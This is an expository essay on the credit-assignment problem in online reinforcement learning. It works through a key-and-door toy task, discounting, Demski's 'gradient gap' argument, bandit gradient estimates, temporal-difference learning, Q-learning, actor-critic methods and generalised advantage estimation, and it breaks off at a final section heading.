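# The credit-assignment problem in online learning: linking delayed rewards to the actions that caused them

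## The problem and its terms

Credit assignment is the problem of using feedback on outcomes to change the particular actions, or parts of a learner, that were responsible for them. It is hardest in online learning, where an agent learns as it acts, from a single stream of experience, and cannot rerun the past. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* illustrates it with an agent that takes the critical action at step 12 and does not see the reward until step 32. Between those steps, the agent takes nineteen other actions and may receive other rewards, some of them larger. The reward at step 32 is just a number, with nothing to link it to step 12, and the agent never finds out what it would have received had it acted differently there.

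An agent can't reliably assign credit by tying each reward to the action just before it, because that action may have had nothing to do with the reward. Even when every action in a chain contributed, an agent that learns this way can learn only the last one, as Agüera y Arcas points out in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025).

### The vocabulary

Most work on the problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard terms. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and it can involve chance ("go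 left two times in three"). The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest possible average return.

Many methods shrink distant rewards before adding them up. They use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the return from step $t$ becomes

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full. With $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, give the general rule: the weight on a reward falls to roughly that level after $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and an agent adapts its behaviour only to consequences within some small multiple of that span. In exchange, fewer random later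 rewards enter the sum, so the learner's estimates jump around less. For the agent that acts at step 12 and collects at step 32, a discount factor of 0.9 leaves about 12 percent of the payoff.

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. An agent sees the full state under full observation, but only part of it, or a transformed version, under partial observation. With partial observation, the agent has to choose actions based on its history, which consists of its past observations, actions and rewards. This makes credit harder to trace, because the fact that connects an early action to a late reward may stay hidden throughout the time between them.

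An episode is a stretch of experience that the learner treats as self-contained, assuming that no action inside it affects reward outside it. A game of chess is the usual example. Dividing experience into episodes simplifies credit assignment by ruling out many possible causes, since the learner cannot blame a defeat in today's game on a move in yesterday's. But the assumption that episodes are independent is sometimes false. *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out that an animal learning about its surroundings cannot divide its life into unrelated pieces.

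### Credit over time and credit over parts

Credit assignment applies to more than actions in a sequence. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes it as the problem of how feedback on a whole strategy should change its interacting pieces, where the strategy could be a set of rules, a staff of employees or a neural network. A company with a bad quarter, for example, has to work out both which decision and which department caused it.

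Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, separates temporal credit assignment, which determines which action in a sequence deserves credit, from structural credit assignment, which determines which components or internal decisions behind an action deserve it. Backpropagation is a good answer to the structural problem for neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Backpropagation starts from an error at the network's output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how much a small change in each weight would change the error, so that each weight gets its own correction.

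Backpropagation needs an error to work from. Suppose a network with a million weights is given a scene containing a key and assigns a probability of one half to picking it up. Backpropagation can compute how each weight would have to change to raise that probability, but not whether the probability should rise. If the only feedback is a reward many steps later, mixed with other rewards, the learning algorithm still has to determine whether picking up the key was a good idea. This is the temporal credit-assignment problem. Pignatelli and colleagues restrict their survey to it and leave aside the assignment of credit to individual weights.

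### The key task

The key task is a small example that a person can solve by hand but an agent still has trouble solving. It descends from a family of three-phase tasks that Hung and colleagues built. In the first phase, the agent does something that brings no immediate reward. In the second, it spends a long time on an unrelated activity that does bring rewards. In the third, it can collect a final reward, but only if it acted well in the first. A later version, the Key-to-Door task in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), gives the agent 15 steps in a room with a key, then moves it to a room full of apples worth one point each, and finally to a room with a door. The paper attributes the difficulty partly to the long delay but mainly to the unrelated rewards from the apples.

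The key task keeps that structure and strips out the rooms, the walking about and the skill of gathering apples:

| Step | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the key or leaves it, each with probability 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 to 11 | Anything; its actions have no effect | +1 or −1 at each step, by a fair coin flip |
| 12 | Arrives at a door | 4 if it has the key, 0 if not |

The state is the step number and whether the agent holds the key. In the basic version, the agent observes both. These twelve steps form one episode, and rewards are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

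Taking the key is worth exactly 4 more than leaving it. The coin flips average out to zero, but their sum in any one episode has a variance of 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.2, which is not much smaller than the 4 gained by taking the key. An agent that leaves the key finishes with a positive return if at least six of the ten flips go its way, which happens in about 38 percent of episodes. When one episode with the key is compared with one without it, the episode without the key has the higher return 13 percent of the time, and the two tie another 12 percent of the time. A single comparison therefore fails to favour the key about one time in four, even though taking it is always the better choice.

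Larger flips make this much worse. If each flip is worth 5 points instead of 1, the variance rises from 10 to 250, while the key is still worth 4. Hung and colleagues worked out the effect for policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Once the variance of the in-between rewards is large, the signal-to-noise ratio of the learner's updates is inversely proportional to that variance. In the main setting of one of their tasks, the variance was 630.

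Discounting does not help the agent in this case either, because it shrinks the one reward that depends on the agent's choice more than it shrinks the noise from the flips. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the door's reward counts for about 1.26 at step 1 instead of 4, a loss of more than two thirds. The standard deviation of the flips falls only from 3.2 to 1.9, because most of the flips come sooner than the door.

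A second version of the task removes the marked episodes. The door uses up the key, a new key appears on the next step, and the twelve-step cycle repeats without a boundary signal or a visible step counter. At first, the agent cannot rule out that the 4-point reward at a door came from a key it took three cycles earlier, or from something it did during the coin flips. The undiscounted return is also no longer usable, because an infinite sum of rewards may not converge. The agent has to discount future rewards or aim for a high average reward per step, which is 1/3 if it always takes the key and 0 if it never does.

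### Where the problem came from

The problem arose in practice before it had its usual name. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. To improve the weights, the program compared its saved score for an earlier position with a score obtained by looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program raised the weights of the features that had counted in the earlier position's favour. In *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Sutton judged that researchers still handled delayed reward in much the same way.

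Samuel also reported that his program sometimes credited the wrong positions. To stop the weights from reacting to trivial differences, he had the program ignore any difference below a minimum size. This excluded many positions, and credit went to those that permitted spectacular moves instead of the earlier ones that had permitted the groundwork. To correct this, he let the gap between the two compared positions grow until the difference passed the minimum, and then adjusted the score of the earlier position. He conceded that this could credit a position too early in the chain, and that nobody had a precise way to assign credit correctly.

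Marvin Minsky stated the problem in general form in 1961. He observed that in a game of chess or checkers, "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and he asked how to divide credit for the success among them. He thought that dividing it equally, with a millionth for each of a million decisions, would work only where the decisions are nearly independent, and that learners built this way would be correspondingly weak.

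Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs, each 64 instructions long. Whenever one worked, the learner strengthened the individual instructions in it. On very simple problems, the learner took about a thousand times longer than random chance. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together. He favoured breaking a task into subgoals so that the learner could register success or failure along the way. This does not help in the key task, where nothing between step 1 and step 12 counts as partial success unless the agent has already learned what the key is for.

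John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the 1970s, addressed credit over parts and credit over time together. They consisted of many small rules that passed payments to one another under a scheme called the bucket brigade. *The Credit Assignment Problem* recounts how the difficulty of getting those payments right split the field. Holland's followers continued to credit individual rules, while De Jong and Smith evolved entire sets of rules and judged each set by its overall performance. Their approach didn't require working out what each rule had contributed, but it gave up Holland's aim of learning online.

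Pignatelli and colleagues collected six later restatements of Minsky's question and found that they share an informal idea of credit as the contribution of a past action to a later outcome. The field has no agreed mathematical definition of credit.

### Four views

Proposals for handling unlabelled, delayed reward fall into four broad views. In the prediction view, the agent learns to forecast its future reward and credits an action when the forecast rises after it. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) developed this idea into a general method. In the averaging view, every action receives credit for all the reward that follows it, deserved or not, and the undeserved credit cancels out over enough repetitions. In the whole-policy view, the learner tries complete policies, measures how much reward each brings, and keeps the best, without assigning credit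 to single actions. In the hindsight view, the agent waits for the outcome and then estimates which earlier action made the difference.

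## Why hillclimbing needs an evaluation function, and why an online learner lacks one

All four views are attempts to make up for an online learner's lack of an evaluation function. An offline optimiser has this function, which returns a score for any candidate the optimiser gives it. Hillclimbing, the simplest way to improve something by trial, shows where an optimiser uses this function.

### Hillclimbing step by step

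A hillclimber starts with a candidate, such as a policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Make a small change to the candidate.
2. Run the evaluation function on the changed candidate to get its score.
3. Keep the change if the new score is higher than the old one. Otherwise, go back to the old candidate.

The second step calls the evaluation function, and the third depends on its result. In the key task, a candidate can be a single number $p$, the probability of taking the key, and its score is the average return, $4p$. A hillclimber at $p = 0.5$ has a score of 2. It tries 0.6, gets 2.4 and keeps the change, and after a few more rounds it reaches $p = 1$. It needs no information about the key opening the door, or about step 1 mattering more than step 7. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Abram Demski, 2019) calls this solving the problem with a sledgehammer. The method fixes the agent's internal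 design, adds up all the reward the agent collects, and compares the totals for different designs.

An optimiser without a formula for the score can estimate it by running the twelve steps many times in a simulator. This is slow because the coin flips add noise to the returns. It takes about 700 episodes with each policy before the difference of 0.4 between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$ is twice its standard error. But a simulator can also replay the same coin flips. If the optimiser does this for one episode with the key and one without it, the returns differ by exactly 4, so two episodes are enough to measure the key's effect.

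Gradient descent is a faster form of hillclimbing. A network with a million weights has a million small changes to try, and testing them one at a time would take a million evaluations. Backpropagation replaces them with one forward and one backward pass, which give the slope of the score for every weight. The optimiser then changes all the weights together:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta)$$

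where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the evaluation function, $\nabla J$ for its slopes and $\eta$ for a small step size. (Descending on an error is the same as climbing on its negative.) If the slopes are exact and the step is small enough, the score goes up, so the optimiser can skip the test in step 3. It still uses the evaluation function, because the forward pass computes $J$ and the backward pass differentiates it.

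### Why an online learner cannot call the function again

Suppose an agent in the repeating version of the key task must test whether 0.6 is better than 0.5. It has no simulator, so it has to run each policy for some cycles and compare the rewards. It cannot replay the coin flips from 0.5 when it tries 0.6. At 700 cycles per policy, this one comparison takes 16,800 steps, and every bad trial reduces the reward the agent actually collects.

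The comparison is at least fair on average, because the door uses up the key and each cycle starts from the same situation. It would not be fair if the door locked permanently the first time the agent arrived without a key. An agent that takes the key half the time would probably lock the door within two cycles. From then on, every policy would have an average return of zero, including the one that always takes the key. The agent could still compare the rewards from before and after the door locked, but the result would no longer measure how much the policies differ, because the agent's own earlier actions would have changed the environment.

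### Delay, label and counterfactual

The online agent lacks three pieces of information: when an action's effects will arrive, which action a reward belongs to, and what reward another action would have brought. Having one isn't enough to work out the others.

Suppose someone tells the agent that its actions affect only the reward at step 12. The agent can then ignore the ten coin flips. But it took eleven actions before that reward arrived, and this information doesn't show whether the 4 points came from the action at step 1, the one at step 7, or several together.

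Labelling the 4 points "earned at step 1" would fix that. The agent would then know that taking the key earned the 4 points, but not whether taking it was a good idea. If agents without a key can earn 6 points through a side door, the 4 points are evidence of a mistake. The label also doesn't remove the delay, so at step 5 the agent can't tell whether its first action will bring more reward.

Now suppose that after each episode the agent learns what it would have received, with the same coin flips, if it had chosen differently at all eleven steps. If it would have received 0 instead of 4, the agent knows that the other choices were worse overall, but it can't tell which one made the difference or when the effect arrived. To isolate the effect of the action at step 1, the comparison must change only that action. A simulator can make that comparison, so an evaluation function that replays episodes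 can supply all three pieces of information.

The reward for an action not taken can be hard even to define. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so Alexei can ask which presses would give the best result. Emmy has no such function, and she takes only one action in her environment.

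This causes trouble if Emmy can predict her own behaviour. Ordinary conditional probability defines the chance of an outcome given an action as the chance of both divided by the chance of the action. If Emmy is certain that she won't take the action, the result is 0 divided by 0. In the key task, an agent that takes the key half the time avoids this problem because both actions have a positive probability. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that a wrong belief about an untaken action can remove the feedback that would correct it. An agent convinced that keys are worthless never picks one up, so it never finds out about the door.

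### Selection and control

Demski's earlier essay *Selection vs Control* draws a more general version of this contrast. A selection process can produce any candidate in its search space, get feedback on it and try another. Earlier trials don't affect how good a later candidate is, and only the final choice matters. His example is simulated annealing, a search method that tries many variants of a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. A control process follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile gets readings from its sensors along the way, but it can't fly the route twice, and each turn affects which turns are possible later.

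In these terms, hillclimbing is selection and an online learner is a controller. One can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller because it can play each real game only once, but it chooses its moves by searching through imagined games. This search is selection within a model, so its results are only as good as the model. Selection can also happen before the controller starts work, as when engineers train a robot's network in a physics simulator. Demski points out that researchers developed reinforcement learning with online agents in mind but now often use it offline, to produce an agent that is already competent when deployed.

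Demski could not turn the distinction into a definition. Perfect feedback doesn't separate selection from control, because gradient descent, a selection process, often works from noisy scores, and a thermostat, a controller, can have a perfect thermometer. A process also doesn't count as selection just because its trials leave later options unchanged. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose odds stay the same, but Demski counted this as control because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull. He thought the difference between offline and online processes came closest, but natural selection looks more like an online process, and he was sure it was selection. He finally suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a process.

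Whether gradient descent counts as selection is also disputed. *Optimisation*, a 2026 essay that separates selected behaviour from behaviour guided by prediction, lists it under selection. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it could count as choosing among all possible small steps according to their slopes. The classification matters little for credit assignment, because gradient descent needs a score either way.

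### The gradient gap

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that learning to act is harder than learning to predict for a basic reason. Any learner, he claims, needs an update or "gradient", by which he means a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. A learner that makes predictions gets this direction "for free". Suppose it forecasts a reward of 2 at the door and the reward turns out to be 4. The forecast was too low, whatever caused the 4, and a simple rule corrects it:

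$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha (r - v)$$

Here $v$ is the forecast, $r$ is the observed reward and $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an observed reward of 4, the forecast moves from 2 to 2.2. The learner doesn't have to try 2.2 to find out whether it would have been closer, because it can score any forecast against the observed reward, which in effect gives it an evaluation function.

A reward of 4 points scores only the action the agent took, not the alternatives. Demski argues that even an agent that can match every reward to its action doesn't know whether to take that action more or less often.

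He concludes that an agent has to get its direction of improvement from something that already has one. The agent learns at least to predict how much reward to expect, then uses those predictions to judge its actions. If it forecasts 4 points with the key and 0 without it, it should take the key more often. Similarly, when a company's profits fall, its managers can use their understanding of the business to separate weak sales from high production costs. They may also decide that a recession explains the drop and that the strategy should stay as it is.

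Demski calls the lack of a direct route from feedback to better actions the "gradient gap". He accepts that prediction can close it, but he finds this inelegant because the agent then needs separate learning procedures for its predictions and its policy. He also thinks the predictions need protection from the policy, which could otherwise gain by corrupting them. Holland's bucket brigade had a similar problem, in which some rules gained strength by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. But a fully protected predictor can't take practical concerns into account, such as which predictions are worth the computing time.

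The argument also applies to "model-free" methods that learn by running a policy repeatedly in a simulator. Demski calls this "100% cheating", since the simulator is already a good model of the environment.

### How well the argument holds up

Demski labelled this part of his essay "intuitive/conjectural". Its premises are not equally secure:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| A learner needs a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement | Conjecture, and too strong: a direction that is right on average can be enough |
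| Prediction supplies a direction, because the learner sees the truth | Observation, for outcomes the learner does get to see |
| An online agent sees rewards without labels, and only for the actions it took | Observation: this is what makes the problem an online one |
| Rewards of this kind give the agent no direction | Conjecture, with known counterexamples |
| Learning to act therefore has to borrow its direction from prediction | Conjecture, with evolution as an exception |

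The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an agent has no direction to climb because it doesn't see the reward another action would have earned. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005) studies a learner that faces a new cost function in every round, picks one point and sees only the cost at that point. In its example, a company decides each week how much to spend on each of several advertising channels and sees only its total profit, not what a different budget would have earned.

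The company can still estimate a gradient if it adds a small random change to its budget each week. Let $f$ be a function of $d$ variables, $u$ a random direction of length 1, and $\delta$ the size of the change. Then

$$\nabla \hat f(x) = \frac{d}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x + \delta u)\,u\right]$$

where $\hat f$ is a smoothed version of $f$, its average over a small ball around each point, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random directions. The learner moves along each random direction in proportion to the score it got there. Good and bad directions both get a push, but the good ones get a bigger push, and the difference is the gradient.

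In the key task, this method works but gives noisy estimates. Suppose an agent starts at $p = 0.5$ and changes $p$ by 0.1 up or down at random. The average return is 2.4 after a change up and 1.6 after a change down, so the two estimates of the slope are $2.4/0.1 = 24$ and $-1.6/0.1 = -16$. Their average is 4, the true slope. But half the estimates have the wrong sign, so the method works without meeting Demski's condition that an update be more likely than not to be an improvement. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) identifies the drawback of using a single point: the size of the estimate depends on the function's value instead of its slope. An online agent also sees single returns instead of averages, and with the coin flips included, its estimates have a standard deviation of about 42 around the true slope of 4.

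The theoretical guarantees are weaker too. Researchers measure an online learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the learner sees the whole loss function after each round, gradient descent keeps its regret over $n$ rounds within a constant multiple of $n^{1/2}$. For a learner that sees only one value per round, Flaxman and colleagues proved a bound that grows as $n^{5/6}$, or as $n^{3/4}$ if there is a limit on how steep the functions can be. Cutting the bound on average regret per round to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds with the full function, 10,000 times as many under the $n^{3/4}$ bound, and a million times as many under the $n^{5/6}$ bound.

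In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) calculated how much a second evaluation helps a learner. The learner minimises a bowl-shaped function of $d$ variables to within an error of $\varepsilon$, with random noise in each round. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds if it sees the full gradient. If it can evaluate two points under the same noise, as a simulator can by replaying the coin flips, it needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$. With one point per round, the worst case takes at least on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. For a function of 1,000 variables, the second evaluation therefore reduces the number of rounds by a factor of roughly 1,000. This advantage mostly disappears for linear functions. The key task is linear in $p$, so its difficulty comes from the coin flips.

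These results deal with only one of the agent's three problems. In both papers, the learner receives a score immediately after each choice, and earlier choices don't affect that score. If this week's advertising brings in customers next month, the company's weekly profit no longer shows how well this week's budget worked, and the guarantees don't apply.

Policy-gradient methods extend the same idea to delayed rewards by crediting every earlier action and relying on the errors to cancel out. Readers raised them as an objection soon after Demski published the essay. He first replied that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, depends on dividing experience into episodes. A reader then suggested a version without episodes, in which each reward strengthens all earlier actions, but distant ones less. Demski initially saw this as a crude built-in model on which recent actions matter most. He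 changed his mind because the decreasing weights could just express how much the agent cares about distant rewards, and he conceded that on this reading REINFORCE was "a plausible counterexample". The reader who proposed the version without episodes had said he was not confident about the theory and doubted that anyone could prove much about such a method.

In the revised version of *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski keeps part of the objection. He now accepts that policy gradients ease the difficulties, but says they add much more noise and suspects they require an assumption of ergodicity. Roughly, this means that the environment keeps returning the agent to the same situations, so that errors can cancel out. The repeating key task does this every twelve steps, but the real world might take longer than the remaining life of the universe to do so. Demski said he was unsure which assumptions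 the method needs.

The ergodicity objection gives the original argument less support than it seems to, because most learned predictions also depend on repetition. An agent can't learn that keys are worth 4 points unless it meets keys and doors, or things like them, more than once. Demski's example of an agent that doesn't need to assume ergodicity is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment but, as Demski and Garrabrant note, is itself uncomputable. The remaining case for a gradient gap is mainly about efficiency, since an agent can learn to act without predicting but will probably need more experience to do so.

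### Evolution as a counterexample

Demski himself offers evolution as a counterexample. It improves policies directly, without predicting anything, because each genome's reproductive success already shows which direction is better.

It can do this because it tries many genomes side by side. Imagine 1,000 animals that each live through the key task once. Half inherit a tendency to take the key, and half a tendency to leave it. The first group averages about 4 points and the second about 0, and the difference has a standard error of only 0.2. If animals with more points have more offspring, key-taking spreads in the next generation. Each group shows what would have happened to the other if it had inherited the opposite tendency. No one has to work out which of an animal's actions mattered, because its whole inheritance succeeds or fails together. In the discussion of his essay, Demski said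 the equivalent for a learning agent would be to take several actions at once and get feedback on each.

Programmers can copy natural selection, as they do in evolution strategies, but they have to decide which candidates reproduce. To do that they must score each candidate, so they still need an evaluation function. Demski compares them to animal breeders, who need to know what they are breeding for.

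None of this helps an animal while it is alive. Evolution changes which genomes are common, but only through births and deaths. An animal that leaves the key and finds the door shut can't try again with the genome of a relative that takes the key. Demski makes a similar point about markets, where unprofitable firms can be weeded out without learning what they did wrong. Evolution can give an animal a brain that learns and built-in rewards such as the taste of food, but that brain then has to use the experience of a single life to work out which of its actions led to the food.

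## Judging actions by a learned prediction of reward

An animal can't go back and try a different action, but it can learn how much food usually follows a given situation. According to the prediction view, it has to learn this before it can judge its actions.

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues for this approach by imagining an agent that always sees its true expected return. If the expected return rises after an action, the action was a good choice on average, and if it falls, the action was a bad one. The agent never has to match a reward to an action. Real agents don't see their true expected return, so they have to learn to predict it.

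### The temporal-difference error

Sutton introduces temporal-difference (TD) learning with a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. He gives rain a 50 percent chance on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday. Under the conventional approach, he waits until Saturday and compares every forecast with the actual weather. TD learning compares each forecast with the next one, so he can raise his estimate for days like Monday as early as Tuesday.

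The same idea works for returns. The return from one step is the reward at that step plus the discounted return from the next, or $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the average return from it under the agent's current policy, so values obey the same relation on average:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Before acting, the agent expects a return of $V(s)$. One step later it has a second estimate of the same return, $r + \gamma V(s')$, which includes one real reward and a forecast from a later situation. The difference between the two is the temporal-difference error:

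$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The agent corrects its forecast by a fraction $\alpha$ of this error: $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$. This is the usual rule for correcting a prediction, except that the agent uses its next forecast in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet.

The error can also be used to judge the action. If the values are correct, the average of $\delta$ over everything the policy might do is zero, and its average for one action is that action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that this does not hold if the values are wrong.

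In the key task, an agent that takes the key half the time has an expected return of 2 at the start. The value is 4 once it holds the key and 0 once it has walked past it. With no discounting, taking the key gives an error of $0 + 4 - 2 = 2$, and leaving it gives $0 + 0 - 2 = -2$. The agent gets this feedback before the first coin flip. Each flip then causes an error of 1 or −1, but that error counts towards the step where the flip happened and not towards the choice at step 1. At the door, the 4 points cause no error because the agent expected them. (Neuroscientists have seen a similar shift from reward to early cue in dopamine neurons.)

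### Why a forecast can be a better standard than the outcome

Learning from a forecast can give more accurate estimates than waiting to learn from the true outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90 percent of the time. She reaches this bad position from one she has never seen, and wins anyway. If she learns from the outcome, she will rate the new position as a win, but if she learns from her forecast for the bad position, she will give the new one a 10 percent chance of winning, which is more accurate because the win was mostly luck.

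Sutton tested this on a random walk. The walk starts in the middle of five states in a row and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves at one end. The learner predicts the chance of leaving on the right, which is 1/6 from the leftmost state and 5/6 from the rightmost. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and trained each learner on each set repeatedly until its estimates stopped changing. The learner that used only the next forecast had the smallest average error, and the one that used the final outcome had the largest.

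Learning from outcomes gives the best possible fit to the training walks, so it is surprising that it doesn't give the best predictions for new ones. Sutton proved that the TD learner's estimates converge to the values implied by the most likely model of the process, given the transitions it has seen. The learner combines information from every walk that passed through a state, whatever happened before or after. This supports Demski's remark that a learned value function has some "model" flavour, even though methods that use one are usually called "model-free". The value function predicts how well things will go, though not what the agent will see.

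TD learning also suits an online agent because it doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. A learner that does have to wait must store its earlier forecasts until the outcome arrives, while the simplest TD learner needs only the last two. The repeating key task has no final outcome to wait for, because its cycles have no marked end.

### Q-learning and actor-critic methods

To choose actions from state values alone, the agent has to know where each action leads. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, avoids this by estimating a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state. This is the return the agent would get if it took that action and then acted as well as possible. After every step, the agent updates its estimate:

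$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The update uses the best of these actions even if the agent takes a different one, so the agent can try a poor action without lowering its estimates for earlier actions.

Demski describes Q-learning as a way to define the equivalent of a fitness function for online problems. An agent with a table of Q-values can look up a score for an action it isn't going to take, which estimates how well that action would have done. It can also update the entry for an action one step after taking it, so it doesn't need a label on the final reward. If the agent keeps a separate entry for every action in every state, keeps trying them all and reduces the learning rate suitably, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1.

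An action's value differs from its credit. Pignatelli and colleagues call value an important proxy for an action's influence and ask where to draw the line between the two. An agent that holds the key at step 7 will assign a value of 4 to every action, although none of them has any effect. Subtracting the state's value correctly gives each action an advantage of zero.

Actor-critic methods use this subtraction. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of $V$. After each step, the critic corrects its forecast by the TD error, and the actor changes the probability of the action it took in proportion to the same error:

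$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action, $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\beta$ is a step size. Suppose the actor in the key task has a single weight, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ as its probability of taking the key. It starts at $p = 0.5$ and has a correct critic. If it takes the key, the error of 2 strengthens that choice. If it leaves the key, the error of −2 weakens that choice by the same amount. With $\beta = 1$, $p$ rises to 0.73 either way. Every update now improves the policy, which more than meets Demski's condition that an update be more likely than not to be an improvement.

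But the critic has to learn its values from what the actor does, and at first both perform poorly. Agüera y Arcas explains that they can still improve each other in turn, provided random moves sometimes bring a reward and the problem isn't too hard. This approach succeeded in a backgammon experiment in the 1990s but initially failed on more complex games.

### Twelve episodes or one

A critic that starts with no knowledge learns the key's value slowly. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with every estimate at zero and has a learning rate of 1, so each update replaces the old estimate completely. Suppose also that every coin flip gives zero reward. The first time the agent brings the key to the door, it gets 4 points and updates its estimate for step 12, but it has already updated step 11 using the old value of zero. The estimate for step 11 becomes 4 in the second episode with the key, the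 estimate for step 10 in the third, and so on. The estimate for taking the key at step 1 becomes 4 in the twelfth. Until then the agent has no reason to prefer either choice, so if it takes the key half the time, it needs about 24 episodes.

In practice the agent would need more episodes. With real coin flips, a learning rate of 1 would make each estimate copy the latest flip, so the agent has to use a smaller rate. At a rate of 0.1, still ignoring the flips, the estimate for taking the key moves by only about four trillionths of a point in the twelfth episode. The estimate takes nearly 120 episodes with the key to get halfway to 4.

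Sutton noticed the same delay in his random walk and suggested two remedies. If the agent stores the episode and updates it backwards, starting at the door, the reward reaches step 1 in a single pass. But then the agent has to wait for the end of the episode before it can learn anything. An eligibility trace avoids the wait. It is a number attached to each state or action that goes up when the agent visits it and fades afterwards. In a table, the rule is

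$$e(s) \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\, e(s) + 1\{s = s_t\}, \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e(s)$$

where $1\{s = s_t\}$ is 1 for the current state and 0 for all others, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the trace fades. Each new error now changes the forecasts for all recently visited states. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the trace doesn't fade, and the surprise of 4 points at the door corrects all twelve estimates in the first episode with the key.

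The trace speeds up learning but makes the updates noisier. When $\lambda = 1$, the errors from step 1 to the end of the episode add up to the whole return minus the original forecast, because all the forecasts in between cancel. The agent is then learning from outcomes again, including the part due to chance. In Sutton's random walk, a $\lambda$ of about 0.3 worked best when the learners went through each training set only once.

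### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues apply the same compromise to the actor's updates. Their generalised advantage estimator adds up the TD errors that follow an action, with decreasing weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The sum is just the first error when $\lambda = 0$, and the observed return minus the critic's forecast when $\lambda = 1$. The table applies the formula to the choice at step 1, with no discounting. The two middle columns give the average credit for taking the key minus the average credit for leaving it, which should be 4. The last column gives the standard deviation that the coin flips add.

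| $\lambda$ | Credit difference, critic at zero | Credit difference, correct critic | Noise from the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 3.58 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |

A high $\lambda$ is necessary when the critic is untrained, but a low $\lambda$ is better once the critic is correct. Schulman and colleagues explain this by treating the TD errors as a new set of rewards. Taking the key doesn't affect the original rewards until eleven steps later, but its whole effect on a correct critic's TD errors appears at step 1, so a low $\lambda$ cuts off only noise. Discounting is less selective, because a $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks the door's reward however good the critic is.

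They tested the estimator on simulated robots. On the simplest task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best results came with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a two-legged robot learning to run, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, and after the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice it had a fast, stable gait. When the robot had to stand up from lying on its back, $\lambda = 0.96$ did about as well as $\lambda = 1$. These experiments show that a critic can reduce noise, but they don't show learning from a single stream, because the simulator reset the robot after every fall and each update on the two-legged robot used at least 50,000 steps of experience.

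### When the agent can't see the key

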